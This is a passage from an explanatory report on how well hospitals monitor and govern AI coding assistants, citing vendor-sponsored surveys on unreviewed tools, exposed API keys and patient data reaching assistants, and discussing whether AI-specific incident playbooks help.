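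Nearly nine in ten also said that AI-written code involving patient data always or usually gets a security or compliance review before release. Both answers can be true because reviewers see only the code that someone submits. Pogorelec points out that an unreported tool also doesn't get checked for a BAA.

Other answers relate directly to the stolen-key and exposed-log incidents. More than half of the leaders said AI-generated code had contributed to passwords or API keys appearing in code, where anyone who steals the code can read them. And 93% said real patient information reaches AI coding assistants at least some of the time, so each of those assistants may hold patient data that the hospital's inventory doesn't list. Only half of the respondents had put a written policy on coding assistants into practice, although most felt prepared to govern them.

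On 17 November, the security company DNSFilter published a report on AI in healthcare. According to *Healthcare firms fail to monitor AI tools* (Geller, 2026), the report describes providers that recognise risks such as improper use by employees but don't do enough to make sure the tools work properly. Security teams are too stretched to monitor everything their organisations adopt. DNSFilter sells software that blocks unwanted internet traffic, so it benefits from concern about unmonitored tools.

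Only 17% of executives surveyed by the identity-security company Imprivata said their existing controls on accounts and credentials were sufficient for AI without adaptation (Gliadkovskaya, *Most health systems deploy AI tools without formal IT approval*, September 2026).

An older survey by HIMSS, a health technology association, gives a rough baseline. HealthExec's *HIMSS survey report*, from March 2025 or earlier, reports that 31% of respondents' organisations actively monitored AI use and 52% did not, while 17% of respondents didn't know. Written policies on acceptable AI use were in place at 42% of organisations. Comparing that figure with Paubox's 50% doesn't establish a trend, because Paubox asked only about coding assistants.

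Gaps in monitoring extend beyond AI systems. WanAware, which sells monitoring services, surveyed more than 600 US healthcare IT executives, and 60% said that between 26% and 50% of their infrastructure lacked sufficient monitoring, according to Health Data Management's *The race to implement AI is leaving security blind spots in place*. A hospital with gaps that large may have trouble keeping a complete EHR access log, let alone matching it to a vendor's records.

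Four of these five sponsors sell security or monitoring products, and all the figures are self-reported. The surveys all found that many organisations don't know which AI tools they have or what those tools do. But none of the figures shows how many hospitals can stop an assistant mid-task or get a vendor's logs within a day.

Exercises come closer to testing performance. Health-ISAC ran seven in regional workshops with member organisations and partners, and published its findings in a 2025 after-action report. According to Industrial Cyber, the recurring priorities included a clear process for declaring an incident and better coordination between technical, operational and senior staff. The exercises covered cyber incidents in general, and organisations that attend such workshops may be better prepared than most. But a hospital that is slow to declare an ordinary incident would probably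 be slower still when a vendor phones with an incomplete account of a stolen key.

### Do AI-specific playbooks work?

No study appears to have shown that an AI-specific playbook shortens incidents or reduces harm to patients. The Council states that plans, agreements with vendors and recovery procedures can significantly reduce response times and limit damage, but it cites no study. The claim is plausible, since responders should reach a vendor sooner if they already have the right phone number.

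The effect on patients would be hard to measure because confirmed incidents are rare and differ widely. Researchers could more easily test performance in exercises, for example by giving 20 of 40 similar hospitals a short AI annex, running the same exercise at all 40, and comparing how long each team takes to suspend the credential and stop the logs from expiring. Faster times at the hospitals with the annex would show that it helps staff in an exercise, but not that it prevents harm in a real incident.
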